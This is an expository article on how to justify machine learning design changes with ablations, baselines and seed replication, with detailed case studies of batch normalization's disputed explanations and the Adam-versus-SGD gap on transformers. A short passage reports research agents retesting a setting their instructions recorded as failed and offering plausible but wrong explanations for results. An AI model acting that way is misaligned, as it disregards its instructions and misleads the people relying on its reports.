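# Ablation evidence and explanatory stories as justification for machine learning design changes

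## What a claim about a design change asserts, and what could support it

Machine learning engineers try to improve a system by changing the model's architecture, the training code, the data, or the settings chosen before training starts. Any such edit is a design change. Whoever makes one usually reports a better score and gives a reason for it. These two claims need separate evidence, though readers tend to accept them together. The improvement can be real even if the stated reason is wrong or nobody has tested the actual cause.

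The definitions below use an invented example. A research agent (a language model with tools that let it propose, run and report machine learning experiments) receives a script that trains a small language model. The agent adds a normalization layer, raises the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003 and runs the script. The final loss is 3.24, compared with 3.30 for the original script. The agent reports that the normalization layer improves the model "because gradients are more stable".

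### What happens in a training run

A model of this kind is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a training run sets them. The script feeds the model a batch of text, and the model predicts each next word. The loss measures how bad those predictions were, so lower is better. The script then computes the gradient, which gives how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. The learning rate, which scales the steps, is a hyperparameter, meaning a setting that someone chooses before training rather than one that training learns. A normalization layer rescales the numbers that pass through the model to keep their spread steady. The losses worth comparing are measured on held-out text, which played no part in training or in choosing the change.

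The baseline is the system without the change, here the original script, and it has to be run under the same conditions as the new system. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents sped up a public recipe that trains an image classifier to 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. The recipe's published time was 27.30 seconds, but the same code took 26.36 seconds under the researchers' own protocol. The agents' best version took 25.15 seconds, a gain of 4.6% over the rerun. Against the published time, the gain would have appeared to be 7.9%, and much of that would have come from the change of conditions. The baseline should also be tuned as thoroughly as the new design, so if the agent tried a dozen learning rates for the new design, it should try as many for the old one.

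Chance also affects the loss. The script draws random numbers to set the starting weights and shuffle the text, and the seed is the number that fixes those draws. Running the same design with a different seed gives a slightly different loss, and the spread among such runs is the seed noise. If five seeds of the unchanged script ended anywhere between 3.23 and 3.35, one run of the new script at 3.24 would be hardly any evidence of a gain. How many seeds are enough depends on the size of the gain. Ning and colleagues used ten seeds to time the image recipe, but for a language-model task they started from one run of the original code, which scored 0.1618 on a composite benchmark called CORE. The agents raised that to 0.2244, which is probably too large a jump for seed noise to explain, but the noise can't be measured from a single starting run.

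An ablation is an experiment that removes or reverts one component and measures how the result changes. The leave-one-out form removes a single component from the finished system, while the add-one form adds a single component to the baseline.

### Three claims in one sentence

The agent makes three claims in its report. The performance claim is that the edited script trains a better model than the original. The attribution claim is that the normalization layer produced the gain. The mechanism claim is that the layer works by steadying the gradients.

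Repeated runs of the two scripts can settle the performance claim but not the attribution claim, because the agent changed two things at once. In the two invented sets of results below, each number is an average over enough seeds that noise is negligible.

| Script | Loss in case A | Loss in case B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| Higher learning rate only | 3.24 | 3.41 |
| Normalization layer only | 3.30 | 3.30 |
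| Both changes | 3.24 | 3.24 |

The agent ran only the scripts in the first and last rows, where the two cases are identical. In case A, the higher learning rate produces the whole improvement, so the performance claim is true but the attribution claim is false. In case B, the layer changes nothing at the old rate and the higher rate makes training worse without the layer, so the improvement requires both changes.

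Case B is awkward for ablation. An add-one test would reject both components, since neither lowers the loss alone. A leave-one-out test would keep both: taking away the layer costs 0.17 and reverting the learning rate costs 0.06, although the whole change gained only 0.06 in the first place. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DAGLoop*, a paper about an agent system that plans its own ablations, define the effect of a component *i* relative to the set *C* of components already present:

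δ(*i* | *C*) = *f*(*C* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*C*)

Here *f* is the score, and higher is better, so a loss must be negated. In case B the layer's effect depends on *C*, and is 0 when *C* is empty and 0.17 when *C* contains the higher learning rate. Wang and colleagues prove that when one component depends on another, the scores of the baseline and the complete system do not determine even the sign of such an effect. Measuring it requires running the version in between. In their example, a new training objective uses a new data representation. The representation may bring no gain alone, and the objective may be meaningless without it, so the right control for the objective is a system that already has the representation.

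Even if case B is true and the layer does matter, the mechanism claim can still be false. To test it, the agent first needs a measure of "stable", such as how much the overall size of the gradient varies from step to step, which it can log with and without the layer. If the layer does not reduce this variation, the explanation fails. If it does, the steadier gradients may still be a side effect that contributes nothing to the lower loss. An intervention would help to settle this. The agent could remove the layer, steady the gradients another way, such as by capping their size, and see whether the higher learning rate now works. Or it could keep the layer and add noise to the gradients until they fluctuate as much as they did without it; if the loss stays at 3.24, stability was not the reason. Wang and colleagues build part of this discipline into their system, whose planner must turn each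 component's rationale into an expected effect, with a measurement and a pass criterion, before the test runs.

A lower loss is an improvement for the model it was measured on, whatever the reason. But people use the reason to decide where else the change will work, and a wrong reason misleads them. Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this in particle physics rather than machine learning. Coding agents had to find a statistic that separates muons from electrons by the arrival times of photons at a simulated detector. In 4 of 20 episodes with one model, and 3 of 8 with two others, the agents' results held up on the data they presented but their explanations did not. Three agents measured the share of photons that arrived in the first fifth or quarter of each event's own time span. At 10 metres the share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents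 concluded that electrons produce the sharper first burst. A fixed window of one nanosecond, applied to the same events, gives the opposite order, with 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. At 25 metres the agents' statistic no longer separated the particles (0.51 for both), and their explanation gave no reason to expect this.

### Lipton and Steinhardt's critique

Researchers were conflating these claims long before they used agents. The best-known complaint is Lipton and Steinhardt's *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), written for a debate workshop at the machine learning conference ICML. The paper also objects to decorative mathematics and loose terminology, but its first two complaints bear directly on design changes: authors present speculation as explanation, and they fail to identify what produced their gains.

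Lipton and Steinhardt accept speculation in papers because intuitions come before precise theories. They object when a paper states a guess as flatly as its results and later authors cite it as a finding. Their lead example is internal covariate shift, which the inventors of batch normalization gave as the reason for its success. They also give examples from their own work. A 2017 paper by Steinhardt, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang asserted that high-dimensional data with many irrelevant features gives an attacker more room to construct attacks, but the three had run no experiment on the effect of dimensionality. A 2015 paper by Steinhardt and Liang attributed poor uncertainty estimates to a lack of "coverage", a term it never defined. Lipton and Steinhardt admit to a reluctance to label an intuition as speculative when it was a core part of the argument.

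Their example of better practice is the paper that introduced dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a neural network during training. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) puts its analogies in a separate section headed "Motivation", which a reader can skip without missing any of the evidence. One analogy draws on a theory of sexual reproduction in which genes become more robust because they must work with a random set of partners. Units that cannot rely on particular neighbours may become more robust in the same way. Another analogy compares ten conspiracies of five people with a single conspiracy of fifty, which fails unless everyone plays their part.

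The evidence in the rest of the dropout paper covers the three claims unevenly. For performance, Srivastava and colleagues report results on images, speech, text and genetic data. For attribution, they trained one architecture on handwritten digits with several methods against overfitting, tuning the settings of each on validation data. Adding dropout lowered the error by similar amounts in two combinations, from 1.62% to 1.25% with a penalty on large weights and from 1.35% to 1.05% with a cap on the size of the weights. The evidence on mechanism is weaker. They hypothesized that dropout stops units from co-adapting, that is, from learning to correct one another's mistakes in ways that fail on new data. They trained two small networks to reconstruct digits, one with dropout and one without, and looked at what the units had learned. Individual units seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots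 in the network with dropout, while most units in the other network seemed to detect nothing meaningful alone. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the break-up of co-adaptation is "probably the main reason" for the lower errors. The "probably" is needed because the two networks had similar test errors, so the comparison supports the view that dropout changes what units learn but leaves open whether that change is what reduces error elsewhere. The abstract nevertheless states without qualification that dropout prevents units from co-adapting too much.

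Lipton and Steinhardt describe papers that propose many tweaks at once without proper ablations, when sometimes a single tweak is responsible for the improvement. Such a paper looks like more work than it is, and its readers copy the useless parts. In other cases, none of the advertised parts produces the gain. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, for example, retuned the LSTM, an old language-model design, and it beat its supposed successors. Lipton and Steinhardt put some of the blame on reviewers, who reward novelty and complexity. They suggest that a reviewer ask, "Might I have accepted this paper if the authors had done a worse job?" A paper with one simple idea that improves performance and two negative results should rank above a paper that bundles three ideas together for the same improvement.

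They write that ablation is "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method". In the table above, a full set of four runs establishes what the layer contributes but does not answer the question about gradients, so ablation is not sufficient. Nor is it necessary, because understanding can also come from checking robustness, examining errors closely, or studying a benchmark. For example, Chen, Bolton and Manning found without ablation that a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions in a reading-comprehension test.

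Ablation can also take too much compute. A change with ten components needs ten extra runs for a leave-one-out study, or fifty with five seeds each. Testing every combination once would take 1,024 runs. Lipton and Steinhardt concede that the breakthrough 2012 paper on ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, combined several techniques without ablations, and that some of these later proved unnecessary. They think waiting for ablations was perhaps not worthwhile for the community, because the results were so significant and the experiments took so many resources. They offer their standards as strong heuristics, and add that in many cases meeting them takes only a few extra days of experiments. Skipping ablations is easier to justify for a result that large than for a 2% drop in loss, where seed noise or a better learning rate could account for the whole gain.

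### When the reason costs nothing

Research agents now edit the training code, run it, read the score and write the rationale. In the three main experiments of Ning and colleagues, agents submitted 1,197 trials, each with a written hypothesis, and no human chose among the proposals or repaired the failures. The system kept 45 of the edits, about one in 27, and nothing suggests that the hypotheses for kept edits took more or less effort to write than the others. Agents also readily justify repeating a mistake. At Amazon, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, watched an agent retest a training length of 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although its instructions recorded that this length had failed. Agents justified such retests by saying that "this time the context is different". Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires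 Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same American health survey and opposite assignments. One found that people with more vitamin D had slightly fewer depressive symptoms (p = 0.0006), the other found no association (p = 0.855), and both used defensible methods. Fa and Culjak conclude that an agent able to produce a polished analysis with almost no effort can try to refute it just as easily, which leaves little excuse for omitting such attempts. This is only partly true for training code, because an agent can write the ablation script in a minute but each run still takes its full time on the hardware, which was between 9 and 19 hours in the more computationally demanding of the two Amazon systems.

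## Batch normalization and internal covariate shift

Batch normalization is a neural network layer that rescales its inputs using their mean and spread over each batch of training examples. In *Batch Normalization* (2015), Ioffe and Szegedy showed that it made an image classifier train much faster, and it soon became a default part of such networks. They said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift". Later experiments confirmed the benefit but not this explanation, and researchers still disagree about why it works.

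### What the layer computes

Each unit in a network outputs one number per example, its activation. For a unit with activations *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ over a batch of *m* examples, the layer takes the mean μ and the variance σ² of those *m* numbers and computes

x̂ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

*y*ᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β

The constant ε is tiny and prevents division by zero. Training learns γ and β along with the other weights.

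Suppose a batch of four examples gives activations of 3, 9, 11 and 17. The mean is 10 and the variance is 25, so the normalized values are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. With γ = 2 and β = 1, the layer outputs −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8. With γ = 5 and β = 10, it returns the original numbers, so adding the layer doesn't restrict what the network can compute.

Suppose an update to the earlier layers doubles every activation and adds 100. The batch becomes 106, 118, 122 and 134, with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 10, and the normalized values don't change. After training, the layer switches to a fixed mean and variance estimated from the training data, so the prediction for one picture doesn't depend on which others share its batch.

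### The explanation and the fourteen-fold speed-up

Each training step changes all the layers at once, so the distribution of a layer's inputs keeps shifting as the layers below it change. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift and argued that it slows training because each layer has to keep readjusting. The shift can also push sigmoid units onto the flat ends of their S-shaped curve, where gradients are close to zero.

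To support their claim that batch normalization helps by reducing internal covariate shift, Ioffe and Szegedy trained a small network with three hidden layers of 100 sigmoid units each to classify handwritten digits. The network was more accurate with batch normalization than without it. They also plotted the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of the inputs to one typical unit, which stayed much steadier with batch normalization. They did not test whether the steadier inputs caused the higher accuracy.

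The evidence on performance was far better. Ioffe and Szegedy added the layer to Inception, a large image classifier, and counted the training steps the model needed to reach 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet.

| Network | Steps to 72.2% | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With batch normalization, 5 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
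| The same with 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The abstract's "14 times fewer training steps" comes from the third row. That network also had no dropout or older kind of normalization, and it used a weaker penalty on large weights, a faster decay of the learning rate, more thorough shuffling and milder distortion of the pictures. The second row is an add-one ablation, in which the layer alone gives a factor of 2.3. The remaining factor of six is partly due to the layer too, because the higher learning rate depends on it, as in case B of the invented example. At five times the learning rate, the original Inception's weights grew until they overflowed. Ioffe and Szegedy reported both rows but didn't separate the effects of the other changes, except to say that the shuffling added about 1% to accuracy.

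Ioffe and Szegedy defined internal covariate shift too loosely to test, as the change in the distribution of a network's activations that results from changes to its weights. A distribution can change in its mean, its spread, its shape, or the way units vary together, and batch normalization adjusts only the mean and spread of each unit separately. They didn't specify which of these changes slows training, or how much change is harmful. In *Understanding Batch Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) remark that such a vague definition makes the idea hard to falsify.

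Other researchers nevertheless treated internal covariate shift as an established problem. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credits Ioffe and Szegedy with having "identified an important problem" and proposes a rival technique for removing the same shift. By 2017 the phrase was drawing criticism. Ali Rahimi used it in a prize speech at NeurIPS that likened deep learning to alchemy, and Lipton and Steinhardt made it their lead example the next year.

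### Putting the instability back

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, derived a testable prediction from the idea. If batch normalization helps by keeping the distribution of activations stable, making the distribution unstable again should remove the benefit.

They trained a VGG network, a standard image classifier, on the small pictures of CIFAR-10. Without data augmentation, batch normalization raised test accuracy from 80% to 83% and sped up training. They then trained a third version with noise added after every batch normalization layer. At each step, the noise gave each unit a new random shift between −0.5 and 0.5 and a new random scale between 1 and 1.25, with some further variation between examples. In the batch above, a shift of 0.4 and a scale of 1.2 would turn the normalized values into −1.28, 0.16, 0.64 and 2.08. At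 the next step, a shift of −0.3 and a scale of 1 would give −1.7, −0.5, −0.1 and 1.1. The following layer therefore received a different distribution at each step.

The noisy network trained almost as fast as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and much faster than the one with no normalization, although its activations were less stable than those of either. Adding the same amount of noise to the unnormalized network stopped it from training at all, so the noise was strong enough to matter. Batch normalization therefore makes a network tolerate unstable activations, but the benefit doesn't depend on removing the instability. A defender of the 2015 account could reply that the shifts caused by the noise average out over many steps, whereas real drift may build up in one direction, but that claim is narrower than the original and would need its own evidence.

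Because the mean and spread of activations may have been the wrong things to measure, Santurkar and colleagues tried a definition closer to the original concern, that a layer must readjust whenever the layers below it change. For each layer, they computed the gradient on a batch, updated only the earlier layers, and computed the layer's gradient again on the same batch. They defined the shift as the difference between the two gradients. If it is small, the update based on the first gradient is still a good one after the earlier layers have changed.

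They measured this in the VGG network and in a 25-layer linear network, which has no nonlinear units. They trained the linear network on all 1,000 of its examples at every step, so that batch sampling could add no noise. Batch normalization left the shift about the same or made it larger. Without batch normalization, the linear network's two gradients were nearly identical throughout training. With it, they were almost uncorrelated, yet the network reached a much lower loss.

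They also replaced the standard deviation with other measures of size, such as the average absolute value. These normalizers don't hold the variance of the activations fixed, and the distributions moved more than in an unnormalized network. Training was still about as fast as with batch normalization, and in the linear network the version based on absolute values did better than batch normalization. Together, the three results are strong evidence against the claim that the layer works by stabilizing distributions.

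### A smoother loss surface

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization helps by making the loss surface smoother. The loss surface is the loss as a function of all the weights. Gradient descent measures the slope at one point and steps as if the slope stayed the same along the way. On a smooth surface that is nearly true, so larger steps are safe. When they moved different distances along the gradient in the VGG network, the gradient changed nearly a hundred times less with batch normalization, especially early in training. The alternative normalizers smoothed the surface too.

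They also proved a theorem about a single layer. Let **g** be the gradient of the loss with respect to one unit's *m* activations in the original network, and **ĝ** the same gradient after someone inserts batch normalization behind that unit. Then

‖**ĝ**‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · [ ‖**g**‖² − (1/*m*)(Σ*g*ᵢ)² − (1/*m*)(Σ*g*ᵢx̂ᵢ)² ]

In the worked batch, adding 100 to every activation left the normalized values unchanged, and so did doubling them. The loss therefore cannot change when all the activations shift by the same amount or scale by the same factor, and the two subtracted terms remove the slope in those two directions. The factor γ²/σ² flattens the surface further when σ is larger than γ, which Santurkar and colleagues say is common. With σ = 5 and γ = 2, the factor is 0.16. If γ is larger than σ, the bound allows the surface to become steeper.

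The theorem compares two networks with identical weights at a single moment and treats γ and β as constants. It doesn't cover training, during which the networks' weights would soon differ. Kohler, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018), in *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*, object that extra smoothness can at best improve a constant factor in the speed of gradient descent, and that the analysis is limited to curvature in one direction. There is also no experiment, comparable to the one with noise, that keeps the layer but roughens the surface to see whether the benefit disappears. The evidence is that smoothness and fast training occurred together. Ioffe and Szegedy had offered the same kind of evidence for their own explanation, though much less of it.

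A more direct test came in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), which examined how curvature relates to step size. On a bowl-shaped loss ½λ*w*², where λ is the curvature, a step of size η multiplies the weight *w* by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last and training diverges. In real networks, the curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays there. This happened with and without batch normalization. In a small convolutional network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, Santurkar and colleagues' smoothness measure also settled at 2/η in both cases, yet the normalized network trained faster at every step size.

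This changes how to read two of the 2018 plots. The VGG network was trained with a step size of 0.1, and its smoothness measure stayed around 20, or 2/0.1, with and without batch normalization. The plot for the linear network showed a large difference, but Santurkar and colleagues had measured as far as 30 times the actual step size. When the 2021 researchers repeated the measurement over the actual step, with four seeds, the difference vanished. They tested small networks and mostly computed the gradient over the whole dataset at once, so ordinary training may behave somewhat differently. They also allow that smoothness at longer distances may explain why normalized networks tolerate larger steps.

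### Larger steps, and residual branches

Bjorck and colleagues had already argued that batch normalization helps mainly by permitting higher learning rates, because it stops activations from growing out of control as they pass through many layers. They trained a 110-layer residual network (ResNet), a chain of blocks that each add the output of a small branch of layers to the block's own input. With batch normalization, the network trained in 165 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1. Without normalization, they had to lower the rate to 0.0001 and train for about 2,400 epochs, and the final accuracy was worse. When they trained the normalized network at 0.0001 too, it did no better than the unnormalized one, averaged over five runs. A rate of 0.003 gave results in between.

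This comparison is well controlled, but it trains both networks at a learning rate that is far too low for one of them. In *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, De and Smith (2020) searched for the best learning rate separately for each network and batch size. In a 16-layer residual network with small batches, the best rates with and without normalization were similar, yet the normalized network still reached higher accuracy and lower loss. High rates helped only with large batches. Both studies can be right about their own networks, since the 110-layer network needs normalization to train at a reasonable rate and the 16-layer network does not.

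De and Smith's own explanation is that batch normalization makes most blocks in a deep network begin training by passing their input on almost unchanged, which keeps the gradients well behaved. Without normalization, the branch in each block has about the same variance as the block's input when training starts, so the variance doubles at every block, from 1 at the input to the first block to 512 at the input to the tenth. With batch normalization, the branch always has a variance of about 1, so the total grows by only 1 per block, and the tenth block's branch supplies about one eleventh of the variance of the block's output.

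If this is the reason, shrinking the branches by hand should work as well. De and Smith removed batch normalization and multiplied each branch by a single learned number α. They trained each network seven times at a range of learning rates and averaged the best five runs. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Network | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
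| No normalization, α starts at 0 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| No normalization, α starts at 1 | 93.0% | failed | failed |
| No normalization, whole block divided by √2 | 92.4% | 88.9% | failed |

In the last row, dividing the whole block by √2 stops the variance from exploding but leaves the branch as strong as the input, and the deepest network still failed. So controlling the activations, which Bjorck and colleagues emphasize, was not enough. Very deep networks also failed to train when De and Smith placed the normalization layers where they no longer shrank the branch relative to the input. Their account is the best tested of the replacements because they produced the proposed cause, a weaker branch, without batch normalization and also removed it while keeping batch normalization. But it explains only why very deep residual networks can train. It leaves an accuracy gap of up to half a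 percentage point, which widens with large batches. It also can't explain the gain in the VGG network, which has no residual branches. Santurkar and colleagues deliberately left out ResNets because the residual connections seem to bring some of the same benefits.

Kohler and colleagues instead explain the speed-up mathematically. Doubling all the weights that feed a normalized unit leaves its output unchanged, so only the direction of the weight vector matters, and γ sets the length. Gradient descent can then search for direction and length separately. They proved that, on one classification problem, this separation makes the remaining error shrink by at least a constant factor at every step, while ordinary gradient descent guarantees only a slower decline. The proof assumes normally distributed data and a specially chosen step size. On the simpler problem of fitting a straight line by least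 squares, the separation brings no better rate than ordinary gradient descent. The mechanism is therefore real in some settings, but the proofs don't establish how much of the speed-up in an image classifier it accounts for.

### Transformers without normalization

Work from 2025 raises the question of whether a network needs to compute means and variances at all. Most of it concerns transformers, the architecture behind language models, which use layer normalization or a close variant. Layer normalization takes its statistics from the activations for a single token (a word, a piece of a word, or a patch of an image) rather than a batch. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, noticed that in trained networks these layers squash extreme activations along an S-shaped curve. They replaced each normalization layer with the S-shaped function tanh(α*x*), where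 α is learned, followed by the usual learned scale and shift.

An image transformer with tanh(αx) in place of layer normalization, where α is learned, reached 82.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.3% for the normalized version. In language models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, trained on 200 billion tokens, the loss differed by at most 0.01 from that of the normalized versions, though these models needed an extra learned scale and careful starting values for α. In Zhu and colleagues' ablations, training diverged without the tanh, and the image transformer's accuracy fell to 81.1% without α. During training α stayed close to the inverse of the activations' standard deviation, so the network had partly learned to normalize its activations. The replacement performed poorly in preliminary tests in place of batch normalization in ResNets, so an account of one kind of normalization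 may not carry over to the other.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, varied the shape of the function one property at a time and found a slightly better one, which scored 82.8%. One property was whether the outputs centre on zero. Shifting the outputs up or down by 1 reduced accuracy by roughly a percentage point, and shifting them by 2 made training fail, so centring matters. To explain why it should matter, Chen and colleagues suggest that centring could "reduce internal covariate shifts". They did not measure such shifts, and their paper appeared seven years after Santurkar and colleagues published their experiments.

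### A defence of the original paper

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) accepts that the original explanation seems to be invalid, and calls "internal covariate shift" a misnomer because covariate shift means something different in statistics. But it says the idea deserves no harsher treatment than the thousands of "similarly vague claims" that appear in machine learning papers every year. It suggests that the example probably became famous because everyone in the audience already knew the technique.

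Ioffe and Szegedy deserve credit for publishing the result for the layer alone next to the fourteen-fold figure, and for describing some of their other ideas about gradients as conjecture. The case is less reassuring about the field. Several research groups spent years testing this one explanation because nearly every image classifier used the layer, and few of the thousands of other claims about design changes will ever get that much attention.

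The failure of the explanation did not weaken the case for using batch normalization, because the drop from 31.0 million steps to 13.3 million came from comparing two training runs and holds whatever the cause. The explanation mattered more for what people would try next. The normalizer based on absolute values, the shrunken residual branches and the tanh function all let the variance of activations drift, so anyone who believed the 2015 account would have had little reason to expect them to work.

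## Why Adam beats SGD on transformers: testing the noise explanation

An optimizer turns gradients into changes to a model's weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is older and simpler than Adam, but it usually does much worse on transformers, and Adam became the default for language models. A leading early explanation was that Adam handles noisy gradients better. Measurements and proofs supported this explanation, but the gap between the optimizers remained when researchers removed the noise.

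### The two update rules

SGD moves each weight *w* against its gradient:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η*g*ₜ

Here *g*ₜ is the gradient averaged over the batch at step *t*, and η is the learning rate. Most people add momentum, which replaces *g*ₜ with a running total, *m*ₜ = β*m*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ, in which older gradients count for less.

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

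*m*ₜ = β₁*m*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)*g*ₜ

*v*ₜ = β₂*v*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)*g*ₜ²

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η*m*ₜ / (√*v*ₜ + ε)

As in batch normalization, ε only prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, so in practice Adam also corrects them during the first steps.

Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 10 and another has one of 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.001, SGD moves the first by 0.01 per step and the second by 0.00001. Under Adam, *m* settles at the gradient and √*v* at its absolute value, so both weights move by 0.001. If a gradient keeps changing sign, *m* shrinks while *v* does not, and Adam takes smaller steps.

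### The case for noise

In *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019) found that even after extensive tuning, SGD stayed far behind Adam on BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in missing words. But SGD with momentum did better than Adam on ResNet-50, an image classifier.

The noise explanation starts from the fact that a batch is a random sample, so its gradient differs from the gradient over the whole dataset. This difference is called gradient noise. If the noise has heavy tails, a few batches have enormous errors, and a single SGD step on one of them can move the parameters far in the wrong direction. Adam limits the size of such steps by dividing by a running measure of the gradient's size.

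*Why Are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* measured the noise by freezing each model at its starting weights and recording how far each batch's gradient was from the gradient over the full dataset. For ResNet-50, the distances clustered around their mean. For BERT, some were far above the mean, and the estimated variance was still changing after ten million samples. The paper also proved that when the variance is infinite, SGD can fail even at minimizing *x*²/2, whatever learning rate is set in advance. Clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a threshold, restores convergence.

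Clipping the whole gradient helped SGD on BERT, but a large gap to Adam remained. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues then designed an optimizer that clips each weight's gradient separately, at a threshold that adjusts to the noise level. On a 12-layer BERT, it reached a validation loss of 1.615, compared with 1.718 for Adam.

This was a much better case than Ioffe and Szegedy had made for internal covariate shift, and it concluded only that heavy-tailed noise is "one cause" of SGD's trouble. But BERT and ResNet-50 differ in far more than their noise. The new optimizer may also have worked for a reason unrelated to outliers, because clipping the gradient's entries one by one leaves little except their signs when the threshold is below most of their magnitudes. Clipping the whole gradient limits the effect of outliers without changing the direction of the step, and that version fell well short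 of Adam.

### Taking the noise away

A larger batch averages over more examples, so its gradient is less noisy. A batch containing the whole dataset has no sampling noise. If noise causes the gap between SGD and Adam, the gap should shrink as batches grow and disappear in full-batch training. *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* (Kunstner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on three language tasks, with two image tasks for comparison, using five batch sizes per task.

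| Data and model | Smallest batch | Full batch | Steps compared, smallest batch and full batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank text, small transformer | 16 | 26,520 | 3,320 and 3,200 |
| WikiText-2, Transformer-XL | 20 | 16,240 | 815 and 320 |
| SQuAD questions, DistilBERT | 32 | 87,680 | 2,741 and 60 |
| MNIST digits, small convolutional network | 256 | 60,000 | 936 and 800 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures, ResNet-18 | 64 | 50,000 | 781 and 768 |

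They searched for the best learning rate separately for each optimizer and batch size, first over powers of ten and then more finely around the best value, with three seeds per setting. They picked the rate whose worst seed had the lowest training loss. They ran both optimizers with and without momentum.

The gap between Adam and SGD was as large in full-batch training as in small-batch training, and larger on some tasks. SGD itself got worse on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. But a full-batch run takes only one step per pass through the data. On WikiText-2, the full-batch runs took 320 steps and the small-batch runs took 32,600. A full-batch run a hundred times longer would have needed more than a month. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues therefore also compared the runs after similar numbers of steps (last column), and the gap on the language tasks still grew with batch size. Penn Treebank gives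 the cleanest comparison because its step counts nearly match, while the 60 full-batch steps on SQuAD are much weaker evidence.

The full learning curves show why the gap grows. Beyond a certain batch size, adding more examples barely changed SGD's progress per step, while larger batches let Adam reach the same loss in fewer steps.

The models were small and trained with constant learning rates, and the runs may cover only the beginning of normal training. The image tasks also showed no clear trend. On CIFAR-10, SGD gained as much from larger batches as Adam did, which Kunstner, Chen and colleagues attribute to batch normalization without testing that explanation. The results do not show whether heavy tails affect training with small batches. They are strong evidence against noise as the main source of Adam's advantage on these language tasks, since the advantage was greatest when there was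 no sampling noise.

### Signs and rare words

With β₁, β₂ and ε all set to zero, Adam's update becomes η*g*/√*g*², which is η times the sign of the gradient. This simpler method, called sign descent, moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to decide whether each weight goes up or down. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues ran it on the same tasks. With small batches it could be worse than SGD, but in full-batch training with momentum it closed most of the gap to Adam and sometimes beat it. Rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length without changing its direction helped less. They present this as a clue to how Adam outperforms SGD, but say that it does not explain why.

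Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, looked to the training data for the reason. The *k*th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/*k* (Zipf's law). Each rare word contributes little to the loss, but together rare words make up a large share of text.

Their simplest model gives each word *k* its own weight *w*ₖ and a loss of ½*w*ₖ², multiplied by the word's frequency πₖ. Gradient descent then gives

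*w*ₖ after *t* steps = (1 − ηπₖ)ᵗ × *w*ₖ at the start

In a simple example, a common word has a frequency of 0.1, a rare word has a frequency of 0.0001, and both their weights start at 1 and should reach zero. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 10 brings the common word's weight to zero in one step, and any higher rate overshoots. At the same rate, the rare word's weight shrinks by 0.1% per step and takes 693 steps to halve. Sign descent with a step of 0.01 brings both weights to zero in 100 steps, because a word's frequency affects the size of its gradient but not the sign.

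Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues then added class imbalance to image tasks that don't normally have it. They started with the ten classes of MNIST digits, which have about 5,000 pictures each, and added about 10,000 classes of five pictures each, made by copying digits and putting a barcode in the corner. Gradient descent and Adam had both solved the original task, but on the new one gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half of the data, while Adam improved on both halves. SGD and Adam also did about equally well on a balanced subset of ImageNet, but Adam did better when the frequency of the *k*th most common class was proportional to 1/*k*. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss could improve SGD. These experiments change the proposed cause directly, so they are stronger evidence than the original comparison between BERT and ResNet-50. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues don't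 claim that imbalance is the only cause, and they note that gradient descent can fit even imbalanced data quickly if the examples have almost nothing in common.

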